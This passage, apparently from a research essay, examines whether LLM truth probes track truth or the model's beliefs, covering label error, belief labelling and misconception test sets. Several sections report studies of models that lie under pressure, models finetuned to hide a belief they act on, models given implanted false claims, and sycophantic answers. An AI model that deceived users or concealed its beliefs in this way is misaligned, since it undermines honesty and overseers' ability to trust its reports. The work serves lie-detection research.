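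A probe that reads truth perfectly is unaffected, since it matches the truth label on all 190 statements. Errors in the belief labels therefore make probes look more like truth probes than they are. Errors in the truth labels make probes look more like belief probes, because they create disagreements between the labels that appear to confirm that a probe reads belief. Some truth labels are wrong, or at least disputed. When an outside validator checked the answers in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark about common falsehoods, the validator chose different labels on 7% of questions.

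If e is the error rate of the belief labels, the spurious share of the disagreement set is:

(1 − d)e / [(1 − d)e + d(1 − e)]

The spurious share is one half whenever e equals d. With d still at 5%, cutting the error rate e to 1% reduces the spurious share to 16%, so a probe that read beliefs perfectly would score 84%. Raising d to 50% while leaving e at 5% reduces the spurious share to 5%. A tester can therefore improve the test by measuring beliefs more carefully, which the next section covers, or by choosing statements the model is more likely to get wrong.

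The errors may also be lopsided. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would make a careless procedure record too many beliefs. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, give a result that covers this case. Let π be the share of items labelled "believed" that the model really believes, and π′ the share of items labelled "not believed" that it really believes. If the mislabelled items are otherwise typical of their true class, then:

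measured AUROC = (π − π′) × real AUROC + (1 − π + π′)/2

With π = 0.6 and π′ = 0.1, a probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would score 0.75. The tester should compare a probe's score with that ceiling rather than with 1.

### How many disagreements are enough

In the test of 1,000 statements with d = 5%, the disagreement set has only 50 items. The usual standard error of an accuracy p measured on N items is √(p(1 − p)/N). The truth-following probe gets 45 of the 50 right, so its accuracy is 90% with a standard error of 4.2 points, and the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is 82% to 98%.

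Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It assumes that the error follows a bell curve, which makes the intervals too narrow on small tests. If the probe got all 50 right, the formula would give a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which remains sensible near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval for 45 out of 50 is 79% to 96%, so the probe still clearly matches the truth labels more often. For 30 out of 50 it is 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, so the probe could follow either label more often.

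Real disagreement sets can be even smaller. GPT-4o accepted only 12 of Koopman and Zuccon's 50 psychology myths. Even if all 12 answers reflect real beliefs and a probe classifies all 12 myths as false, the Wilson interval for the probe's truth accuracy extends down to 76%.

When mistakes are rare, finding enough disagreements means labelling many statements. For a probe that scores near 50%, getting the margin of error down to 5 points takes about 384 disagreements, which at d = 5% requires roughly 7,700 labelled statements. Rewording the ulcer myth ten times doesn't help much, because a probe that misclassifies one version will probably misclassify the others. To account for related items when computing intervals, Lu resampled whole questions, keeping all the answers to each question together.

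A larger sample also doesn't correct wrong labels. If half the disagreements are spurious, a perfect belief reader will still score about 50% on 5,000 of them, and the narrow confidence interval will make the wrong conclusion look well supported.

### Statements on which the model has no belief

The formulas apply only if the model accepts or rejects every statement. If it has no stance on some of them and the tester forces a yes-or-no label anyway, the label is close to a coin flip. About half of these statements will then be in the disagreement set, even though the model has no belief about them for the probe to detect. In the 2,000-statement example, 100 such statements would add about 50 meaningless disagreements.

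It is better to give these statements a third label, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose, and leave them out of the belief score. The tester should then compute truth accuracy twice, once on all the statements and once on those with a belief label. Only the second can be compared with belief accuracy. If the two accuracies cover different statements, their difference no longer equals d(2b − 1), and a probe could appear to match belief better than truth merely because the tester removed the hard statements from one score.

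A model can be uncertain about a statement and still have a belief about it, so deciding which statements belong in this group takes some care. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives the example of a coin flip. A model that consistently puts the chance of heads at 50% has a coherent belief, whereas a model whose internal estimates contradict each other may have none. A yes-or-no label fits neither case, but a tester studying uncertainty would want to keep the coin flip and drop the incoherent case.

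Lu used a simpler rule, dropping any pair of answers if the model's probability of "Yes" was between 0.3 and 0.7 for either answer. The share of pairs kept varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5-14B kept 94% on film questions, while OLMo-3-7B kept only 23% on maths. A probe's score after such a filter applies only to statements on which the model is confident, so the share of pairs removed should be reported with the score.

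## Finding out what the model believes

A belief label needs evidence that the model takes a statement to be true, and the methods economists use to get such evidence from people don't work on language models. One method is to offer a choice of bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Another method is to pay for accurate forecasts. Under the Brier score, a person who announces a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect 79 cents from announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents from announcing 1, so the honest forecast pays best. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive the payment and might not care about money.

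### What counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model, where researchers can read and change every number. They want to find a representation that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to work out what to write. They propose four conditions for calling such a representation a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: its verdicts match the truth reasonably often.
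- Coherence: its verdicts fit together, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing an answer.

A test of belief should include an accuracy condition, because a representation that does no better than chance on facts the model usually gets right is probably not how the model keeps track of facts. The condition can't require perfect accuracy, or no model could have a false belief.

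Smith and colleagues define belief by behaviour instead. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they say a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict what it will do by treating it as an agent with that belief. An internal representation of the belief might be sufficient, but it isn't necessary.

Behaviour is a better basis than activations for labelling a probe's test set, because the probe already reads the activations and the labels should come from somewhere else. Herrmann and Levinstein objected that there is little behavioural evidence about models, since models only produce text. That objection has weakened since 2024, because testers can now give a model tools and a realistic task and see which facts it relies on.

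Behaviour may still leave the exact content of a belief open. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who says that a keycard is at home, which doesn't show whether they believe it is on the bed or just somewhere in the bedroom. Similarly, a model might act as if stress causes ulcers without showing whether it believes stress is the *primary* cause. A tester should label the exact sentence that the probe will read, and include questions that a model would answer differently depending on whether it believed the stronger or the weaker claim.

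### A labelling procedure

A tester can assign belief labels in six steps:

1. Fix the context. Use the same system prompt and role in which the probe will read the activations, because the model's stance may differ elsewhere.
2. Ask about the statement in several wordings and formats, such as true-or-false, yes-or-no and multiple choice with the options shuffled.
3. Ask about the negation in the same formats.
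4. Combine the answers into one number and compare it with thresholds chosen before looking at any probe scores. Label the statement "no belief" if it falls between them.
5. Give the model related tasks and check whether it relies on the claim.
6. Challenge the claim and check whether the model keeps it.

For step 4, let s be the probability that the model accepts the statement in a given format and n the probability that it accepts the negation. A simple measure of support is:

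support = [s + (1 − n)] / 2

Asking about the negation as well as the statement corrects for a model's tendency to accept any statement. If the model accepts both with probability 0.9, the support is 0.5, which correctly counts as no belief. Asking only about the statement would have given 0.9.

Here are invented results for a model and the statement "Stress is the primary cause of ulcers":

| Format | Accepts the statement (s) | Accepts the negation (n) | Support |
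|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Yes-no question | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Multiple choice, shuffled | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

The average is 0.83. If the tester has chosen 0.8 and 0.2 as thresholds, the statement passes as provisionally believed.

The tester should keep s and n as well as the final label, because the label alone doesn't show whether a 50% is coherent, as for a coin flip, or comes from incoherent answers. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 give a support of 0.5, and so do answers of 0.85 and 0.85, but only the first pair adds up to 1, as coherent answers must.

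Repeating the procedure with a fresh set of wordings gives an estimate of its error rate. If each run mislabels a share e of yes-no statements, and the errors are independent, the two runs will disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the statements. Disagreement on 4% of statements therefore suggests an error rate of about 2%. If the model is mistaken about 5% of the statements, even a 2% error rate means that about 28% of the disagreement set is spurious, where the disagreement set is the statements whose belief and truth labels differ. The estimate does not include errors that both runs share, such as those caused by a misleading system prompt.

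### Statements the model knows nothing about

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, in work accepted for the 2026 EMNLP conference, consider truth labels from reference works poor proxies for what a model knows, because they cover even statements that the model never had the chance to learn. Researchers usually can't see the training data to check where the model's knowledge differs from the labels, so a probe trained on those labels may learn the researchers' labelling choices rather than what the model believes.

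They define their three categories with thresholds. Let φ be a statement, ¬φ its negation and K the information that the model retained from training:

- φ is **true** for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- φ is **false** for the model if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ.
- φ is **neither** if both probabilities fall below their thresholds.

The thresholds ζ and ξ can take any value above 0 and up to 1. If both are 0.4, "This fair coin will land heads" would count as both true and false. Thresholds above 0.5 prevent this, but they label the coin statement "neither", the same label they give to statements about places that were not in the model's training data. This is another reason to keep the underlying numbers.

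Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad created statements that no model could have learned by inventing the things they describe. They broke real names into short runs of letters, counted which runs tend to follow which, and generated new names with the same patterns. They discarded city and country names that appeared in a geographical database or were too similar to a Google result, which left 219 of 500 invented cities and 138 of 250 invented countries. One statement is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They built three datasets this way, on city locations, the medical uses of drugs and word definitions, each with about 7,000 to 8,500 true, false and "neither" statements.

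They then tested 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. One method was to ask the model directly, with a multiple-choice question. Another was a difference-in-means probe with a rule that lets it abstain. Their own three-way probe combines separate linear classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither", and reads every token in the statement instead of only the last. The table gives the average Matthews correlation coefficient over the 16 models, where 1 is perfect agreement with the labels and 0 is no better than guessing:

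| Dataset | Direct question | Difference-in-means probe | Three-way probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Medical uses | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Word definitions | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The difference-in-means probe often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. In the three-way probe, the directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, so a low score for truth doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats a statement as false.

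Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use dataset labels to train the three-way probe, to pick its best layer and to score it, so their results don't show that the probe reads the models' knowledge better than a direct question does. For example, the statement "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" is labeled "true". A small model that never learned about this drug should answer "neither", but the score would count that answer as a mistake.

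The rule that decides when a probe abstains, conformal prediction, also depends on the dataset's labels. It uses a separate set of labelled statements to work out which labels are plausible for a new statement, and guarantees that the dataset's label is among them at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee doesn't cover the model's view. Only the invented statements have labels based on what a model could have learned, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these stand-ins need further validation. A classifier could also recognize the invented statements by their unfamiliar names, without detecting whether the model has a view on the claim.

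The invented statements are still a useful check on the labelling procedure. A tester can mix some in with the real ones and count how many the procedure labels "believed". The results for direct questions also show that one question isn't enough, because rewording the instructions or shuffling the answer options sometimes changed a model's score substantially. Many models were also biased towards one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often.

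### Testing use and resistance to challenge

Consistent answers could still be a memorized phrase that the model uses nowhere else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, designed tests of "belief depth" to find out whether false claims that they had put into a model were more than that. One of the claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. Their tests of generality check whether the model relies on the claim when nobody mentions it, and they are easy to adapt to the ulcer myth:

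| Test | Cake example | Ulcer version |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Write a leaflet for patients with a new ulcer |
| Consequence of the claim | Describe heat safety rules for a commercial bakery | Advise an employer on reducing ulcers among staff |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | Estimate how many ulcers a four-day week would prevent |

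Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one better. Slocum and colleagues skipped ambiguous responses. That suits a study of which claim the responses fit more often, but a tester assigning belief labels should count ambiguous responses as evidence of no belief. Otherwise a model that relies on the false claim in 3 responses and is unclear in 17 would appear to believe it 100% of the time.

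Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model would keep to the claim when challenged. In one test, a system prompt told the model that someone had finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. Another asked it to find the errors in a text that assumes the claim. In a third, a second model argued against the claim for four turns of conversation, pointing out contradictions. The researchers also gave a reasoning model more time to think, to see whether its own reasoning would lead it to reject the claim.

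A model that gives up a claim when challenged may have believed it beforehand. A sensible person who believes the ulcer myth will drop it after hearing good evidence against it. A challenge that contains no new evidence, such as "Are you sure?", is therefore a fairer test of the earlier belief. Some models also give in to almost any objection, so a tester can challenge well-known truths in the same way and compare how often the model abandons them.

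Suppose the model from the ulcer example completes 20 related tasks. In 15 of them it treats stress as the main cause, in 3 it recommends a test for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and in 2 its view is unclear. It sticks to the myth in 16 of 20 challenges, compared with 19 of 20 for well-known medical facts. "Believed" is a reasonable label, though the tester should set the pass marks for these steps in advance too.

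If the leaflets had mostly recommended the test for the bacterium, the model's answers would have conflicted with what it did in the tasks, and the statement would belong under "no belief". Such a conflict occurred in a model that Slocum and colleagues finetuned to accept a false law of gravity. The model used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text.

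Running every step on thousands of statements would take a lot of work. A tester could apply the first four steps to all of them, and use the tasks and challenges only on the disagreement set and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is useful because some beliefs that look correct at step 4 may turn out not to be.

### When the model may be lying

A model has little reason to lie about ulcers, so direct questions are a good start. Smith and colleagues agree that questioning a model is often enough to find out what it believes, if the tester checks that its answers stay consistent when the questions are rephrased. But a model that is keeping up a lie may also answer consistently, in which case its answers don't show what it believes.

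The usual way around this is to ask in another context, where the model has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this to test whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It first gives the model a prompt that encourages lying. Separately, without pressure, it asks about the same claim three times, and for yes-no claims it adds two indirect questions. A language model judges the answers by strict rules. For example, "some people say" doesn't count as a clear answer. If the model shows no settled view, MASK records that it has no belief instead of calling it honest or dishonest.

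MASK's procedure covers the asking steps well but doesn't test whether the model uses the claim or defends it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that MASK also skips belief questions in scenarios where the system prompt supplies the relevant facts, because those facts are already in the context. In those scenarios, MASK assumes that the model believes what the prompt tells it.

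Smith and colleagues doubt that assumption. In one of these scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays an agent guarding classified documents under the White House and, despite a breach, assures the President that they are safe. Its reply includes stage directions, such as a description of its own posture. The model seems to be writing fiction, so it may not believe the documents exist. MASK's belief labels are therefore more convincing for widely known facts than for facts invented for a scenario.

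Asking the model in a neutral context also assumes that it believes the same thing under pressure, which may be false because a prompt can change what a model believes as well as what it says. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies by Kretschmar and colleagues, has the same problem. According to Cooney and colleagues, Kretschmar and colleagues verify the beliefs of the models they trained themselves, but count a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in *any* context. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. This stricter rule suits a probe better because the probe only uses activations from that context.

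Related tasks can help reveal a belief that the model denies. Cooney and colleagues finetuned a model to assume that its user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, the model uses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", which shows that it relies on the assumption. On similar tasks outside the training data, their models used the trained gender much more consistently than earlier models did, including one from Liars' Bench. This is a reason to be cautious about the belief labels for the earlier models.

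The translation is informative partly because we know what the model is trying to do. Smith and colleagues note that an action reveals a belief only if we also know the goal. If a model writes a bad leaflet about ulcers, it may believe the myth, or it may be trying to please a user who does. In purely conversational tests, both the goal and the belief are often unclear, and there may be no action to compare with what the model says.

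Verifying beliefs also limits which lies a tester can study. To label an answer as a lie, the tester must show that the model believes something else, which already amounts to detecting the lie. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity, because it restricts the test to lies that are detectable in at least some setting. They verified beliefs by reading the model's written reasoning, where it openly discussed what it was hiding. A detector that reads the same reasoning did best in their comparison, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and they attribute part of its lead to how they chose the models. A test like this can't measure how well a detector would catch a model that hides its belief in every setting.

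### Why a probe shouldn't supply the belief labels

Testing a probe against belief labels taken from another probe's reading of the activations is circular, though a tester may want to do this when a model's words are unreliable. Suppose a model accepts the ulcer myth in every question, task and challenge, but a probe trained on truth labels gives the statement a score of 0.2. If the tester takes the belief label from this score, it will be "false", the same as the truth label, and the myth will drop out of the disagreement set. A second probe trained the same way will probably also score the myth as false, and the tester will count this as a correct reading of the model's belief when it shows only that the two probes are alike.

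Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, define a model's beliefs in a way that has this problem. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, and interpreted the true statements it accepted as the model's "baseline belief set". Only statements labelled "true" can enter the set, so this definition rules out false beliefs.

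They then retrained the probe on the same activations, with statements about invented things labelled as true. On word definitions, this flipped up to 40% of the probe's truth classifications. Relabelling statements about well-known fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, flipped at most 8.2%. The flips are a useful measure of how much a probe depends on its training labels. But the model's beliefs couldn't have changed, because the model hadn't, so the probe's classifications are a poor record of those beliefs.

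Slocum and colleagues also used a probe in their tests of internal representation. They trained it on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to multiple-choice answers about the implanted claim. They counted it as evidence of belief if the probe scored both the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. In a stricter test, they trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths and checked whether these probes could pick out a claim that wasn't in their training data.

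Together with behavioural tests, this is reasonable extra evidence about whether a model has absorbed a claim. But Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean disbelief, since the training documents might have left some other trace. A truth probe also can't give independent evidence about whether truth probes detect beliefs, so a tester choosing belief labels can use Slocum and colleagues' tests of generality and robustness and leave out the probing.

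Probes have often been more accurate than the model's own answers, so one might still trust a probe over the answer. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined that gap in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On GPT-J, a probe beat direct answers by 71.0% to 50.4% on a set of true and false assertions called CREAK, by 88.6% to 84.1% on science questions, and by only 62.5% to 61.8% on general yes-no questions. Some researchers had interpreted such gaps as models "lying" about what they knew.

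Liu and colleagues compared how confident the probe and the answer were when they disagreed, and distinguished three cases:

- In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.
- In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues use the word without claiming that the model intends to deceive.

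Most disagreements were of the first two kinds. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Averaging the probe's and the model's probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%, so the model's answers contained information that the probe did not capture. The comparison also favoured the probes because they were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After GPT2-XL was finetuned on true question-and-answer pairs, its own answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

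These results come from two models that are now very old, with one prompt format per experiment, and Liu and colleagues expected better prompts to change the pattern. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found even larger gaps between probes and direct questions in newer models, but their probes had also learned from labelled examples. In both studies, the probes matched the dataset labels better than the models' answers did, which doesn't show that they measure the models' beliefs better.

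## Building test cases from common misconceptions

Once a tester can label a model's beliefs, they need statements that the model gets wrong. Popular myths are a convenient source because they are false, well documented and easy to collect, but a myth separates truth from the model's belief only if the model accepts it. If a model rejects "We only use 10% of our brains", the truth label and the belief label are both "false". A probe that scores the statement as false isn't tracking popular belief, but it could be tracking either the truth or the model's belief.

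### TruthfulQA and its labels

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built *TruthfulQA*, the best-known collection of this kind. It has 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. They wrote the questions to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely given the model's training text. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would get seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

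Lin et al. tested their first TruthfulQA questions on the largest GPT-3 and removed any that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380, almost half of the final set, without testing them. Because the rest were screened against only one model, which is now obsolete, a researcher who probes a Llama model on TruthfulQA can't assume that it accepts the misconceptions. Even some of GPT-3's errors may not have reflected beliefs, since the unusual syntax of a question could have caused them.

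People have also disputed the labels. TruthfulQA counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false. "No comment" counts as truthful, whatever the model believes. Some answers can change over time, such as whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. The outside validator disagreed with 7% of the labels, though Lin and her colleagues suspected that some of these disagreements were the validator's mistakes.

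*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) described a simple decision tree that could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. Lin and her colleagues responded with a new version that pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer.

### Whether recent models still accept myths

Koopman and Zuccon tested four models on the 50 psychology myths. The models accepted between 8% and 24% of them, while two groups of people accepted 63% and 51%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8%, which is only four myths. Some of the items are also debatable. For example, "True" may be a reasonable answer to "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people".

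Koopman and Zuccon also had a model explain why each statement is a myth, then supplied the explanation along with the question. Acceptance fell to 8% for GPT-4o and to zero for the other three models. They concluded that the models already had the knowledge to refute the myths. That may be right, but the prompt presented each statement as a myth, and they didn't try it on true statements, for which a model might write equally persuasive "debunkings".

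Richter, Spitzer and colleagues tested language models on myths about the brain and learning in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*. The models judged about 80% of statements correctly, according to Neuroscience News' *brain myths*. But they did worse when a teacher's practical question took the myth for granted, as Moeller and Spitzer (2025) report in *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?*. Those answers may have been sycophantic, so they don't establish that the models believed the myths. But they show that a true-or-false question can make a model's rejection of a myth look firmer than it is.

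*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. On 28 statements about autism, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini had an error rate of 44.8%, compared with 36.2% for 178 people in Spain. The comparison is hard to trust because, in the paper's own figures, people agreed with the 18 myths only about 22% of the time on average. The paper also doesn't specify which versions of Claude and Gemini were used.

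The item figures are still useful because they show that a statement can appear on a list of myths without being a popular belief. The most widely accepted of the 18 myths, that autism makes people react unpredictably, had 37% agreement, and 11% agreed that autistic children are aggressive by nature.

### Constructing the set

A tester can build a set of misconceptions in six steps:

1. **Collect myths with sources, and write a matching truth for each.** Check every label against current evidence and add a date if the answer could change.
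2. **Measure popular belief.** Use a survey of a named population. For example, Sparks (2025), in *The Top 5 Myths Elementary Teachers Believe About the Science of Learning*, describes a survey in which nine in ten primary teachers across 11 countries accepted "learning styles" or similar myths.
3. **Screen every statement on the model under test**, using the belief-labelling procedure from the previous section.
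4. **Sort the statements** by truth, model belief and popular belief.
5. **Match the groups** on length, wording and plausibility.
6. **Add obscure falsehoods** that neither people nor the model believe, written in the same style as the myths.

*TruthEval* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) is another source for the first step. Its 885 statements include 102 misconceptions, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is the only human-made object visible from the Moon. Khatun and Brown define a misconception as something most people believe, but they didn't measure how many people believe each one, so the second step still has to be done.

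They also show why the third step needs several wordings. They gave Mistral-7B each statement in five wordings, four of which should get the same answer and one the opposite. The model said it was true that palm oil in cattle feed had changed Canadian butter when asked in three of the wordings, but called the claim inaccurate when the user said they believed it.

Most myths will fail the screening. If a model accepts 8% of them, finding 100 accepted myths takes about 1,250 candidates. TruthfulQA's questions, TruthEval's misconceptions and the 50 psychology myths total only 969, even before removing duplicates. At GPT-4o's acceptance rate of 24%, about 420 candidates would be enough.

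When the model accepts few myths, screening errors distort the results more, as in any small disagreement set. If the model accepts 8% of myths and screening has a 2% error rate, about 19% of the myths recorded as accepted would be spurious. Screening those again with fresh wordings would remove nearly all the spurious ones if the errors were independent. Some errors will recur, though, because a confusing statement is likely to cause an error both times.

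Here are seven statements after screening. The support scores are invented, and the thresholds are 0.8 for acceptance and 0.2 for rejection. The popularity labels for learning styles and autism come from the surveys above, and the others are assumptions.

| Statement | True? | Support | Model's belief | Popular? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress is the primary cause of ulcers. | No | 0.83 | Accepts | Yes | Accepted myth |
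| Infection is the primary cause of ulcers. | Yes | 0.14 | Rejects | No | Matched truth |
| Dust is the primary cause of ulcers. | No | 0.02 | Rejects | No | Obscure falsehood |
| We only use 10% of our brains. | No | 0.03 | Rejects | Yes | Rejected myth |
| We only use 35% of our brains. | No | 0.05 | Rejects | No | Obscure falsehood |
| Students learn best in their preferred learning style. | No | 0.52 | None | Yes | Left out of belief scores |
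| Autistic children are aggressive by nature. | No | 0.02 | Rejects | No | Unpopular myth |

Only the first two statements are in the disagreement set for truth and model belief. The rejected myths and obscure falsehoods are still worth keeping, because they help to identify what a probe follows:

| Comparison | Probe that follows truth | Probe that follows model belief | Probe that follows popular belief |
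|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted myth and its matched truth | Scores the truth higher | Scores the myth higher | Scores the myth higher |
| Accepted myth and rejected myth | Scores them equally | Scores the accepted myth higher | Scores them equally |
| Rejected myth and obscure falsehood | Scores them equally | Scores them equally | Scores the myth higher |

An ordinary set of myths and corrections contains only the first kind of comparison, which can't distinguish model belief from popular belief. The second kind can, because both statements are false and popular and differ only in whether the model believes them.

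### Matching the wording

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) show how much a probe could learn from style. They described each answer in the new version of TruthfulQA by six features, including its length and its number of negations and hedges. A simple classifier given only these features distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Negations were the most informative feature. The paper's project page reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

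This is partly unavoidable, because the natural reply to a myth is "No", but it can badly mislead a classifier. Namjoo and colleagues used TruthfulQA to train a classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B, then tested it on 131 questions where the false answer had the features typical of a true one. Its accuracy was 26.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

They also wrote a program that removes the pairs most responsible for the pattern. The six features had an AUROC of only 0.528 on the 476 pairs it kept out of 790. After training on those 476 pairs, the Llama classifier scored 45.0% on the 131 questions, which is better but still below chance.

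A tester who writes new statements can avoid much of the problem by changing a single word, as in the ulcer examples. Running a classifier that uses only style features is a quick way to check the finished set. This check should cover the belief labels as well as the truth labels, since the myths a model accepts may differ in style from those it rejects.

### How text likelihood can pass for belief

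A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text. For a statement made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the log probability is:

log P(statement) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the statement's probability is their product, 0.01. Every extra token lowers the product, so the comparison is fair only between statements of about the same length.

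People repeat myths, which makes sentences stating them likely. A probe that measures likelihood will therefore score a myth highly, and if the model also accepts the myth, the probe will appear to detect belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which studies the outdated beliefs of historical characters, lists as a limitation that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also questions whether such probes measure truth, since models learn largely by imitating human text.

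A model could assign a high probability to the 10% myth without believing it, because articles debunking the myth also repeat it. Likelihood is also a poor guide to the truth on questions about common misconceptions. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports gains of up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA from choosing answers that are surprisingly likely, rather than just likely.

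The best control is to compare myths the model accepts with myths it rejects that have similar log probabilities. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) supports using log probability to measure plausibility, in models with or without instruction tuning. If the probe still scores the accepted myths higher, log probability doesn't explain the difference. The tester should also use log probability as a rival classifier and report its AUROC on the belief labels. If the probe's AUROC is no higher, there is little evidence that the probe detects belief.

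Matching statements on log probability may leave few to test, because a model probably tends to accept the myths that its training text repeats without correction. If few remain, the tester can instead fit a regression that predicts the probe's score from log probability and belief, and check whether belief helps predict the score after accounting for log probability.

### Correctness probes on TruthfulQA

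In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA's labels. They gave each model questions, each paired with a correct or incorrect answer, read the activation at the last token, and tested the probe on questions it hadn't seen. The probes' AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.97.

They compared this with the models' own uncertainty. One measure, P(True), is the probability that the model says "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. For Qwen2-7B, they compared P(True) with a classifier that checks whether an activation is closer to the average for correct or incorrect answers:

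| Dataset | AUROC of P(True) | AUROC of the activation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

Cho and colleagues attribute the result to the model confidently asserting the misconceptions, so that its output reflects its belief instead of the truth. But they didn't screen the questions for each model. If Qwen2-7B accepted every misconception and rejected every correct answer, P(True) would have an AUROC near 0. A score near 0.5 suggests a mixture of true and false beliefs, or that P(True) measured little here. Another of their comparisons gave 0.64 for the same model and benchmark.

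If the model really is mistaken on about half of the questions, a probe that read its beliefs would also score about 0.5. The classifier's score of 0.929 is therefore some evidence that it doesn't just follow belief. But it may not follow truth either, because TruthfulQA's incorrect answers are mostly popular misconceptions, and a classifier could do well by marking answers that sound like myths as false.

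The results on other datasets make this a serious possibility. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 across the other three datasets in the table, much lower than we would expect from a general truth probe. Wording may also contribute. Cho and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and that the probe still worked on paraphrased answers. But their paraphrases only added openings such as "To be precise" and left any negations unchanged.

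Shifting Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote answers changed its error rate, which was 61% at one extreme and 52% at the other. Random directions had almost no effect. So the probe's direction influences what the model writes, but a direction that makes the model avoid popular myths would too, whether or not it represents truth.

Cho and colleagues also trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. To measure it, they sampled five answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and a three-to-two split gives 0.67. Cho and colleagues report that these probes failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but they don't give the probes' scores.

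This comparison doesn't test truth against belief, because entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, not which answer it accepts. Entropy is 0 whether the model always repeats the ulcer myth or always gives the right cause. It would be better to train one probe on correctness and another on the belief labels from the screening, then score both on accepted myths, rejected myths and obscure falsehoods.

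### Probes for student misconceptions

In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) looked for information about specific mistakes, using multiple-choice maths questions from Eedi, an education dataset that labels many wrong options with the misconception behind them. One question asks for the solution to 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7. The right answer is 10 ≤ n, and the wrong option 2 ≤ n has the label "When solving an equation, uses the same operation rather than the inverse".

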